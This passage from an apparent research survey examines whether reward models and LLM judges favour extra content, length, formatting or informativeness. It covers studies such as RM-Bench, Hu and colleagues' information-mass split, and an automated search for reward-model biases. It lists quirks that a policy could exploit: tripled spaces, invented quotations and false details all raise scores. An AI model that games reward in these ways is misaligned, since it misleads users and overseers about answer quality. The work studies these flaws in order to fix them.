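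These results are evidence against a strong general preference for coverage. The instruction was to add explanation and context, and the newer reward models did not give visibly higher scores for doing so. They could still have a smaller preference for added content that is outweighed by a penalty for length. For example, if the added explanation raised the score by 0.5 points and the added length lowered it by 1 point, the verbose solution would score lower overall. The pattern could also differ on open-ended questions, where people more often want the extra material.

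Results from *RM-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark, suggest the opposite. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the benchmark starts with detailed answers formatted in Markdown, a simple system for headings, lists and bold text. A language model rewrote each as a detailed answer in plain text and as a concise answer. Pairing the three versions of a correct answer with the three versions of an incorrect one gives nine comparisons. In the three hardest, the incorrect answer has more detail or formatting.

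*RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to do better than chance when style favored the wrong answer. Only two of the three hard comparisons differ in detail, and the third compares plain text with Markdown, so the result combines the effects of content, length and formatting. It also predates the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested, so the different findings may partly reflect changes in how developers train reward models.

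### A question about Rome

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports a small example in which an extra fact lowered the score. Nikulkov trained a reward model based on the language model Qwen3-32B so that its score after each word or part of a word would estimate the final score. This shows how the score changes over the course of an answer.

Nikulkov scored five answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?", and "Rome" scored highest. "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" scored lower, although the addition is true. The score fell when the extra phrase began and partly recovered by the end. Nikulkov attributes the recovery to the model detecting no factual error in the phrase. Two false additions, "Rome, GA" and "Rome, also known as The City of Love", also reduced the score.

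The example shows that this reward model does not give a higher score to every true addition, but it is weak evidence about other questions. "It is Rome" also scored lower than "Rome", although it adds no facts, so the lower score for adding "the Eternal City" could be a penalty for any extra words. Additions are also unusually unhelpful when a question has a one-word answer, while someone planning a trip might welcome the same phrase. This model was trained on data from the same Skywork collection as Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, yet those models tended to give longer answers higher scores, which is another reason not to generalize from one question.

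Nikulkov gives a similar example with a request for the first 10 Fibonacci numbers. The score dropped when an answer continued to an eleventh number. The extra number goes against the request, so the lower score is reasonable and is not evidence for or against coverage bias.

### Which edits kept correctness fixed

A test of coverage bias needs an edit that adds new content and leaves the answer just as correct. Some of the edits in these experiments meet those conditions much better than others.

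| Edit | What it added | How the researchers protected correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Longer text (Reber and colleagues) | Mainly restatement in the stretching example | Told the rewriter to change nothing else |
| Longer text (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | New facts as well as words in the exercise example | Told the rewriter to change nothing else |
| Vaguer text (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | More topics, with less detail on each | Gave no instruction about accuracy |
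| Verbose math solution (Fein and colleagues) | Explanation and context | Checked the short solution and told the rewriter to keep its answer |
| "The Eternal City" (Nikulkov) | One true fact | Chose a phrase that is easy to verify |

Only the addition to "Rome" clearly meets both conditions, and it is a single example. The math edit comes next because the right answer is well defined. Correctness is hard to compare in the vaguer texts. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that vague statements are less falsifiable, so a vague version may contain fewer errors because it claims less. A reward model that preferred it for that reason would be responding to the risk of error, not to the number of topics.

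Automatic checks can catch some bad edits. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on surface features, includes edits that cut redundant text from an answer. It rejects an edited answer that is empty, identical to the original, or has less than 55% token overlap with it. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process. For code, the minimum overlap is 75%, because small changes can break a program. In math and code, the edited answer must also keep every number.

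These checks would catch a rewrite that lost most of the content, like the one about pills and talking, but not a small change of meaning. Inserting "not" into one sentence of a long answer can make the answer false while leaving every number and nearly all the tokens unchanged. Checking each added claim would be more reliable but slower.

Deleting material may be safer than adding it, because simple deletion introduces no new claims. Researchers could start with a full answer, verify every statement, and then remove a section that the request does not need. The main risk is removing something the answer requires. Deletion would also avoid most of the style changes that occur when a language model rewrites the whole text. However, the full version would still be longer, so a higher score for it could be a reward for length. Separating the effect of length from the effect of content would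 require another version in which filler of the same length replaces the deleted section.

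## Separating the effect of content from the effect of length

Padding an answer with filler can show how much of a higher score comes from added words and how much from added content.

### A test with three versions

Three answers from the date-sorting example are enough for such a test: the minimal one, the padded one, and the one that adds a relevant detail (the fuller version in this table). The scores are invented.

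| Version | Added words | New points | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Padded | 15 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Fuller | 15 | 1 | 2.9 |

The fuller version scores 0.9 above the minimal one, and the padded version divides that gap into two parts:

$$\underbrace{(2.3 - 2.0)}_{\text{length effect}} + \underbrace{(2.9 - 2.3)}_{\text{content effect}} = 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9$$

In this example, a third of the gain comes from the extra words and two-thirds from the new point. If the padded version had also scored 2.9, the reward model would have a length bias and no coverage bias. Scores vary widely between answers, so an experimenter would average these differences over many prompts, using only prompts that a minimal answer already satisfies.

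The weakness of this design is that repetitive padding makes an answer worse to read. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that expanding an answer without new information may still change its fluency, style and perplexity, which is a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds the text. Suppose the minimal version scores 2.0, and a reward model adds 0.5 for the extra words and 0.4 for the new point but subtracts 0.8 for repetition. The padded version then scores 1.7 and the fuller one 2.9, so the calculation gives a length effect of −0.3 instead of 0.5 and a content effect of 1.2 instead of 0.4. Trying several kinds of padding would show how much the result depends on the choice of padding. A researcher could also compress the fuller version to the length of the minimal one, which avoids padding but may make the text terse.

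*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) uses nearly this design on answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. It adds irrelevant text, repeated material or new relevant material to each answer. The irrelevant and repeated text changed the score only slightly, while the new relevant material raised it much more. But the scorer was an embedding-based measure intended to detect new relevant information, so the result is not evidence of what reward models prefer. The study mainly shows that researchers can make such versions in quantity.

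### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues appear to have been the first to split a preference for long answers into a part that depends on content and a part that does not. They call the two parts information mass and desirability. Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept an answer, and it depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the instruction, which they define as a conditional entropy. Their main assumption is that the quality a judge perceives, $Q$, grows with the sum of desirability $D$ and information mass $H$:

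$$Q \propto D + H$$

On this account, length has no direct effect. Longer answers win because they usually contain more information.

To test this, Hu and colleagues had a 2023 version of GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, first normally and then with prompts meant to change one of the two components. The same model judged each altered answer against the normal one, so a win rate of 50% would mean no preference.

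One altered answer was the normal answer pasted three times, which tripled its length but left its information mass unchanged. It won less than half of its comparisons. Answers that followed a prompt to be verbose, with trivial and unrelated details, also lost most of theirs, although their entropy was about the same as that of the normal answers. As expected, win rates rose with the amount of information. Answers told to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly won 65.8% of comparisons and answers limited to the most crucial points won 16.0%, with normal answers in between.

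These results resemble the three-version test, with the pasted answer as the padded version and the detailed answer as the fuller one. They suggest that this judge rewarded content rather than length. But the two answers differ in length, and an answer that repeats itself twice is more obviously defective than most texts. The judge may have favored extra words in general but penalized repetition.

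When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with a smaller judge, Llama3-8B, the pasted answers had a significantly higher win rate, but Llama3-70B gave the same result as GPT-4. So length alone can affect a weak judge's choices, even when the extra text is just a copy. Many reward models are built on language models about the size of Llama3-8B, though their training on preference pairs may change how they react to copies.

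Hu and colleagues also had 25 people with expertise in language models compare the answers. They preferred the detailed answers in 61.6% of comparisons and the concise ones in 10.8%, close to the judge's figures, so the judge's preference for detail was hardly a bias by the standard of human preference. In contrast, when Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened finished answers, people usually disliked the longer versions. Asking for a thorough answer probably produces more useful material than asking for an existing answer to be made longer.

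### Problems with the split

Under the additive formula, information adds as much to a bad answer as to a good one. If added detail raises $H$ by 0.3, quality rises by 0.3 whether the answer's desirability is 0.9 or 0.1. If quality were the product of $H$ and desirability, the same detail would add 0.27 to the good answer and only 0.03 to the bad one. The product formula seems more natural for subjects like medical advice, where more detail about the wrong drug is worth little. The experiments cannot distinguish between the formulas, because they change desirability at only one level of information and information at only one level of desirability. A test would need plain and detailed versions of both correct and incorrect answers.

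Entropy is also an indirect measure of information. Hu and colleagues calculate it as von Neumann entropy, following earlier work on evaluating language models. In that approach, a language model represents each token of the text as a vector, and a matrix built from these vectors has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 and show how evenly the vectors spread over different directions:

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

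If all the vectors point the same way, the entropy is 0. If they spread evenly over four directions, it is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Repeating a text adds few new directions, so the entropy stays about the same. But entropy is at best a rough guide to coverage, because it does not count the points a text makes. A vivid paragraph about one risk could have a higher entropy than a plain list of five, and adding an irrelevant paragraph would probably raise the entropy too.

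*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) instead estimates, for each pair of answers, the share of one answer's content that the other lacks, using BERTScore, a tool that matches words by meaning. It then includes this unique content and the length in characters as separate predictors in a regression on human preferences. The variance inflation factors, which measure how far each predictor overlaps with the rest, were all below 2, so the other predictors explained less than half of the variation in either length or unique content. The two therefore vary independently enough in ordinary pairs of answers to estimate their effects separately. Like entropy, though, unique content includes false or irrelevant material.

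Length and entropy also rise closely together in their data. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same instructions within five length ranges and compared the results with its normal answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average length in words | Entropy | Win rate against normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
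| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Up to about 700 words, length, entropy and win rate all rise together, so the table fits a preference for length or for information equally well. In the last row, entropy is higher but the win rate is lower. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. That may be right, but without a separate measure of desirability, the same explanation would fit any result that contradicts the formula.

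The AdapAlpaca benchmark is meant to correct for length bias by comparing each answer with a reference answer from the same length range. With this matching, the win rate of the detailed answers fell from 65.8% to 55.4%. A model asked for a longer answer usually adds content, so the longer references also contained more information. The 10-point drop therefore includes part of the effect of content as well as the effect of length. Length differences can also remain after matching, because the ranges are 200 words wide and a 20-word answer could be compared with a 190-word reference.

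### Informativeness bias

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a length-matched test. It examines vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as LLM judges. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and two answers, and had to pick the better answer. In one case, the question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the image did not show the name, while the other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, recognized that the image did not show the name.

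Zou and colleagues define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. To measure it, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, and told it to ignore correctness. On 100 pairs from each of two benchmarks, its choices matched those of human annotators 91% and 94% of the time.

The researchers then divided the pairs by which answer people had preferred. In one group people preferred the more informative answer, and in the other they preferred the less informative one, which Zou and colleagues take to mean that correctness decided the matter. Informativeness bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the groups:

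$$\text{IB} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{people prefer more informative}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{people prefer less informative}}$$

On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3% of pairs where they preferred the more informative answer and in 26.3% of pairs where they preferred the other. Its bias is the difference between these rates, 59.0 points. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would have a bias of 100 points, while one that always agreed with people or guessed at random would have a bias of 0.

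Some of this difference could arise because the mistakes in the second group may be harder to see. But a judge that missed the mistakes and guessed would be right about half the time. GPT-4o was right only 26.3% of the time, picking the more informative answer in nearly three-quarters of the pairs where people preferred the other one, so something about those answers made GPT-4o more likely to pick them.

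It is less certain why the judges preferred the more informative answers. The criteria for informativeness were helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, so the more informative answer is roughly the one that looks better to someone who can't see the picture. The judges hardly used the picture either, since removing it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%. Their instructions also followed a common format that lists depth and detail among the things to consider, although the human annotators worked from the same criteria. In the park example, the more informative answer differs by giving a specific name, which is not the same as covering more points.

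To remove the effect of length, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair through repetition or wordiness, with strict instructions to add no new information. They kept only pairs whose answers then differed by at most five words in length, and measured the bias again in percentage points.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, before | After matching length | VL-RewardBench, before | After matching length |
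|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

After the shorter answer was padded to equal length, between 61% and 83% of the bias remained, depending on the judge and the benchmark. These judges therefore still tended to favor the more informative of two equally long answers, which length bias alone can't explain. These percentages may be too high, however, because the shorter, padded answer was usually the less informative one. If the judges disliked padding, they had another reason to choose the more informative answer.

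Zou and colleagues call informativeness bias the root cause of length bias. More informative answers tend to be longer, so a judge that favors information will also seem to favor longer answers. Using the same kind of calculation, they found a much smaller length bias, 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and it shrank when they applied a correction aimed at informativeness. This makes their explanation plausible, but the length-matched test shows only that judges favor information apart from length. To show that this preference causes length bias, they would have to match pairs on informativeness and find that the judges no longer favored longer answers. The drop in every row of the table suggests that length has some effect of its own.

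The study also differs from a test of coverage bias because the informative answers that people rejected were mostly wrong. Its result is therefore about judges that put information ahead of correctness. Such judges would probably also favor additions that are true but needless, but the experiment did not test this.

### Other attempts to control for length

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) describe a related fault they call concreteness bias, the tendency to give more credence to answers with specific details such as numbers, technical terms or citations. They wrote test cases in which the wrong answer has the attractive feature, and kept the longer answer in each pair to less than twice the length of the shorter one. They chose that limit because, at about that ratio, length began to affect a judge they had trained. The full set has 80 cases covering six kinds of bias, and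 many LLM judges often picked the wrong answer.

A two-to-one limit on the length ratio may be too loose. *JudgmentBench* (2026) studied human raters, and its results are compatible with raters responding mainly to which text was longer and less to how much longer it was. If LLM judges do the same, an answer that is 20% longer could have nearly the same advantage as one that is twice as long.

*JudgmentBench* also had annotators compare pairs again after a model had written new outputs to a requested word count, so that the longer output in each pair became the shorter one. Suppose the better output wins 70% of the time when it is longer and 60% when it is shorter. If the reversal changes only the direction of the length effect, quality adds 15 points to an even 50% and length adds or subtracts 5. But a shorter output also has less room for content, so the 5 points would include the value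 of whatever the model left out. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that its calculation does not separate length bias from real differences in quality.

With a rubric grader, small edits to answers separate the effect of length from the effect of content more clearly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) made such edits to a language model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed.

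| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Paraphrase the answer | About +1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Mentioning a topic did not raise the score, but naming a specific item raised it by far more than the key advice was worth. If the two additions were similar in length, this shows a preference for recognizable content rather than extra words. The preference follows fairly directly from the scoring method, because a named item can satisfy a criterion even if the answer doesn't use it. A trained reward model has no list of criteria, so there is less reason to expect the same pattern from it.

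### Tests on trained reward models

The main experiments by Hu and colleagues and all of the tests by Zou and colleagues used LLM judges. There is less evidence on trained reward models, and most of it does not separate content from length.

Hu and colleagues scored their concise, normal and detailed answers with ten trained reward models. The average scores were 1.16, 3.23 and 4.09. These averages mean little because each model has its own scale, but all ten models scored the detailed answers highest and the concise answers lowest. Reward models of that time therefore commonly gave fuller answers higher scores. The result doesn't show why, because the researchers did not match the answers on length or score the pasted copies with these models.

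To compare reward scores at similar lengths, *A Long Way to Go* (2023) grouped a language model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the average score rose within each group. Suppose that before training, 80 short answers average 1.0 and 20 long ones average 2.0, and that after training, 20 short answers average 1.1 and 80 long ones average 2.1. The overall average rises from 1.2 to 1.9, but the average within each group rises by only 0.1. The other 0.6 comes from the shift toward long answers. In the real data, the gains within groups were also much smaller than the overall gains, so rewards rose largely along with length. But the long answers presumably contained more than the short ones, so the gain associated with length could still be a reward for content.

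*RM-Bench* separates formatting from detail, but it does not separate detail from length. In the chat portion, correct answers averaged 40 tokens in the concise version, 351 in the detailed plain text and 423 with Markdown, so the detailed plain text was almost nine times as long as the concise version. Formatting is also imperfectly separated from detail. In the safety portion, correct answers averaged 172 tokens in plain text and 385 with Markdown. Formatting marks alone don't seem to explain a difference that large, so removing the formatting may also have removed some content.

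The benchmark has three kinds of comparisons. In hard ones, the wrong answer has more detail or formatting, in easy ones, the correct answer has more, and in normal ones, the two answers have the same style. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three. The table includes a baseline model that *Patterning in Practice* trained in the ordinary way and several models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which were trained on heavily curated preference data.

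| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B baseline (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

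The best recent models have nearly closed the gap, so training on preferences does not inevitably produce a strong preference for detailed or formatted answers. That preference still appears, as in the Gemma baseline, when developers train on older data without correcting for it. Some scorers show the opposite pattern. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model in the original benchmark, was right in 69.4% of hard comparisons but only 57.5% of easy ones.

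Fein and colleagues tested three of the Skywork-V2 models in the table on math problems, and the models ranked correct solutions lower when the solutions were verbose. On *RM-Bench*, the same three models do better when the correct answer has more detail or formatting. The models may reward Markdown but not long explanations, or reward detail in chat but not in math. Errors in the verbose math solutions could also account for part of the difference. Separate accuracies for the nine comparisons would help explain the difference, since some of the comparisons involve only plain text.

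No published study appears to have tested trained reward models on all three versions of an answer: the original, a padded version, and an equally long version that adds something true. Bharadwaj and colleagues made answers vaguer while keeping their length roughly constant, but the edited answers covered more in less depth. Nikulkov scored one answer with a filler phrase and another with a true extra fact about Rome, but the additions differed in length and only one question was used.

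An example from *RM-Bench* shows what a version padded with empty words would add. The trained reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong and lowered the score to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the drop caused by the error. *RM-Bench* attributes the higher score to length, but the added phrase also makes a new, though vague, point. The researchers could have added seven empty words instead, such as "which is what the thought experiment illustrates". A score near 4.66 would suggest that length caused the increase, while a score near 4.47 would suggest that content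 did.

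## Searches for preferences that nobody specified in advance

In the controlled experiments described so far, researchers picked an attribute, such as length or vagueness, and tested whether it affected the score. This approach can only test for preferences that someone has already thought of. Two newer methods use language models to propose the attributes and use the reward model's scores to help select which proposals to keep.

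### What a fixed list can miss

Much recent work still starts from a list of predefined attributes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* covers five style biases, including character count and paragraph count. *BiasReducer* (2026) starts with attributes such as length and confidence. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses a longer list of 15 attributes, including broad qualities such as clarity and informativeness.

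An unrequested section makes an answer longer, adds paragraphs and probably makes it look more informative. A test of any of these attributes could therefore detect coverage bias without identifying it as such. A developer who saw only a length bias might penalize long answers, but that would hardly affect the `newest_first` setting in the date-sorting example, which adds only about 40 characters.

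A preference can also be limited to certain requests. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) measured how list formatting changed the scores of Skywork-V2-8B, a trained reward model (listed in earlier tables as Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B). Across 512 varied prompts, turning an answer into a list changed its score by an average of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, but across 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the score by 2.30. A preference for extra content could similarly depend on the type of request.

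### An evolutionary search

Wang and colleagues looked for attributes that raise the reward but make answers worse. They wrote 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice or TikTok video ideas, and generated prompts for each one. Six language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers. The search that followed had four steps.

1. A language model looks at several answers to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores it sees, so that high-scoring answers appear to be bad ones. This encourages the model to propose faults.
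2. Another language model edits answers to add each proposed attribute and is told to change as little else as possible. The original and edited answers form a counterfactual pair.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the better one. The search drops attributes that do little for the reward or that the judge tends to favor.
4. A language model writes four variations of each surviving attribute, and the search tests these in the same way. The main search ran for five rounds.

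Two numbers decide whether an attribute survives. For an attribute $A$, let $y_i$ be the original answer to prompt $x_i$ and $y_i^A$ the answer with the attribute added. The bias strength for the reward model $r$ is the average change in score:

$$R(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[r(x_i, y_i^A) - r(x_i, y_i)\right]$$

The bias strength for the judge is a win rate, where $j_i$ is 1 if the judge prefers the edited answer and 0 if it prefers the original:

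$$J(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i$$

The search looks for attributes with $R(A)$ above 0 and $J(A)$ below 0.5, meaning the reward model scores the edited answers higher on average but the judge usually prefers the originals.

The strangest result was that tripling the spaces between words raised the reward model's score, an effect that probably nobody would have listed in advance to test. The result came from a typo in one of the sampled answers, which led to the proposal that spelling mistakes raise the score. Adding spelling mistakes lowered it by 0.40, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91, and the search ended with triple spaces. In the final test, on questions about politics, tripling the spaces raised the score by at least 1.00 on average, while the judge preferred the result in only 2% of pairs.

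After the search, Wang and colleagues repeated the measurements on new prompts with three rewriters: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They removed duplicate attributes and kept only those they thought people would find undesirable. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, which they tested on a further set of prompts. For ten of these, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with the attribute and the judge preferred answers without it, with both differences statistically significant.

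### Results for added content

Several of the 17 candidates add content the user did not ask for. The table gives test results for six of them, listing figures for the three rewriters in the order above.

| Added content | Kind of request | Change in reward | Judge prefers the fuller answer | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on assumptions and edge cases in each docstring | Python debugging | +0.77, +0.56, +0.26 | 43%, 50%, 35% | Neither |
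| Checklist for reporting the behavior to the platform or police | Help with unethical behavior | +2.07, +1.77, +0.58 | 12%, 33%, 16% | Both |
| A silent or natural-sound variant of every idea | Ideas for TikTok videos | +3.06, +2.01, +0.01 | 42%, 51%, 44% | Reward model |
| Short explanations of terms in parentheses | Questions about the AI's consciousness | +2.16, +1.47, +1.54 | 36%, 39%, 26% | Both |
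| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% | Both |
| A sentence on "what would change my view" | Political opinions | +3.08, +1.99, +1.71 | 43%, 59%, 33% | Reward model |

The docstring notes are the closest to the additions that worry programmers. A docstring is the text inside a Python function that describes what it does, and the notes list the assumptions and edge cases that the code handles. The notes failed the test for both scorers, but the test was strict. An effect had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters, and the researchers multiplied the p-values by 17 to allow for the number of candidates. The adjusted p-value for the reward model was 0.074, against a threshold of 0.01. Without the adjustments, the second-strongest of the three results would have had a p-value of about 0.002. All three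 estimates are positive, so a small preference for such notes is still quite possible.

The reward model favored answers with a reporting checklist, while the judge usually preferred the answers without one. The checklist is an odd addition because the user had asked for help with something like cheating on a test. Adding an extra variant for every TikTok idea produced large increases in reward with two rewriters, but the judge had no clear preference.

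The search counts a candidate as a bias for both scorers only if the judge dislikes the addition. Coverage bias requires only that an addition raises the score without making the answer better. By that standard, the TikTok variants and the sentence about changing one's view are arguably better examples than the checklist, because the judge treated the fuller and plainer answers as about equally good. The TikTok case is not clear-cut, though, because people who ask for ideas often want more of them, so some might value the variants even if Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

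Length could still explain part of these results. The rewriters had instructions to keep each answer's approximate length, style and tone, but one added sentence can greatly lengthen a short answer. In one published pair, the original answer to a question about airplane trails was "I can't help with that." Adding advice to see a mental health professional took it from 5 words to 18. Length might also explain why the results differed between rewriters. With Grok 4.1 Fast, the TikTok variants raised the reward by only 0.01, although the edited answers nearly always contained them. If Grok kept closer to the original length, the larger increases with the other two rewriters may have come mostly from extra words. Comparing the lengths of the three sets of rewrites would help settle this.

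That example has another problem, because coverage bias concerns additions to an answer that already does its job. A five-word refusal gives the user almost nothing, so a reward model could reasonably score it higher once something is added, even something slightly off the point. The explanations in parentheses are a clearer case because the original answers were usually complete. When one user asked for a short answer about whether the AI had subjective experiences, the rewriter added three parenthetical remarks, one of which explained "self-awareness" as "subjective experience". Such additions raised the reward by at least 1.47 on average with every rewriter.

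Nearly all of the ten confirmed biases involve adding a phrase or a sentence, with triple spaces as the obvious exception. A general preference for more text would make many such candidates succeed regardless of content, but on the mixed prompts, adding links lowered the score from Skywork-V2-8B by 0.84 and adding an affirmative phrase lowered it by 0.48. Thirteen topics, including math problems, medical advice, how-to guides and explanations of scientific concepts, produced no candidates that reached the final test. The confirmed biases come mostly from sensitive or unusual conversations, where the answers were often refusals or disclaimers.

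### Invented details

One of the confirmed biases was a preference for made-up quotations. When a prompt asked about an event that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that attributed a short quotation to a named official or agency. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was part of a broader bias, so they wrote a more general attribute by hand, which covered specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a gap of that size means a 93% chance that the answer with the false details is the better one, but the judge preferred that answer in only 15.6% of pairs.

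In this test, the rewriters also had to preserve the answer's approximate length and whether it refused the request. If they followed these instructions, the increase of 2.52 is harder to attribute to extra words or to replacing a refusal with an answer. The result goes beyond coverage bias, because the score rises even though the additions make the answer less correct. It also resembles the judges' preference for an invented park name in the study by Zou and colleagues, though here the scorer is a trained reward model. The model might not give a similar bonus for true but needless details. Specific facts may have raised the score by making a vague answer look like a real one, and many answers to ordinary questions are already specific.

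An attribute may also be worded more narrowly than the preference behind it. The search found a preference for quotations from officials, and the link to false details in general was a human guess. The reporting checklist might likewise reflect a broader preference for practical steps, safety advice or any extra content. To distinguish these, researchers could add several kinds of material to the same answers and see which ones raise the score.

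### When the judge shares the preference

If the judge also favors fuller answers, the search will drop an attribute that adds content, however much the reward model overvalues it. The search would therefore miss coverage biases that the judge and the reward model share.

There is some evidence that LLM judges have such preferences. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on seven judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A larger language model rewrote wrong answers to appeal to known biases. When the judge then picked the wrong answer, the larger model used the judge's explanation to identify new biases. It tested each new bias by rewriting the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with one correct and one subtly incorrect answer, to appeal to that bias. A bias counted as valid if the judge made more mistakes than before.

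The search repeatedly found preferences for completeness, elaboration and even irrelevant information. In another experiment, Lai and colleagues started the search with only social biases, such as gender stereotypes, and it still found a preference for completeness in two of the three judges tested and for elaboration in the third. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, elaborating on the wrong answers raised the error rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, slightly more than simply making them longer, which raised it to 43.5%. The two kinds of edit overlap, however, since elaborated answers are also longer.

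Lai and colleagues tested whether length caused the additional mistakes by cutting the rewritten answers back to about their original length. They argue that length was not the main reason, but their results seem to point the other way. On RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, the rewrites raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, and cutting them brought it down to 27.9%. For a Mistral judge, the figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Most of the increase disappeared for both judges. However, cutting an answer also removes the content at its end, so the drop is equally consistent with a preference for content or for length.

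The study also set a low threshold for counting a bias as valid. One of the biases listed for Qwen3-8B raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. The number of biases found therefore means little, and the large individual effects are more informative.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much stronger than these judges and may not share their preferences. It clearly preferred the plainer answer for only three of the six additions in the table above: the reporting checklist, the explanations in parentheses and the mental health advice. But these additions had already passed a filter that removes those the judge likes, so the results don't show how the judge treats added content in general. Human raters could replace the judge in the final tests, at least for additions that the reward model strongly favors.

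### Explanations tested in both directions

RewardExplainer, the method that He and colleagues developed, starts from a pair of answers that a reward model has already scored. A small language model, the explainer, reads the prompt and both answers and writes short explanations of the difference in score, such as "provides additional context for each category". An explanation $m$ must then pass two tests. Adding the behavior to the lower-scoring answer $y^L$ should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer $y^H$ should lower that one's:

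$$r(x, y^L_{+m}) - r(x, y^L) > 0 \qquad\qquad r(x, y^H_{-m}) - r(x, y^H) < 0$$

Requiring both partly protects against the side effects of rewriting, which RATE addresses with a second rewrite. Suppose the behavior itself adds $a$ points to the score and any rewrite changes the score by a further $e$. The first test measures $a + e$ and the second measures $-a + e$, so an explanation passes both only if $a > |e|$. If a rewriter also fixes typos and this raises every score by 0.5, a behavior that adds 0.2 passes the first test but fails the second.

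The explainer first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o. It then writes several explanations for each of 4,000 new pairs. Those that pass both tests become chosen examples, and an equal number of the others become rejected examples. Direct preference optimization then trains the explainer on these examples, without a separate reward model, to make it more likely to write explanations that pass.

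He and colleagues evaluated the method on 300 unseen pairs for each of three reward models. The table shows how often an explanation passed both tests. The ranges cover three different explainers.

| Source of the explanations | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset list of attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o, without a list | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
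| RewardExplainer before learning from the tests | 31.8–33.0% | 25.5–27.7% | 35.9–39.9% |
| RewardExplainer after learning from the tests | 44.4–48.4% | 38.0–41.4% | 42.9–45.3% |

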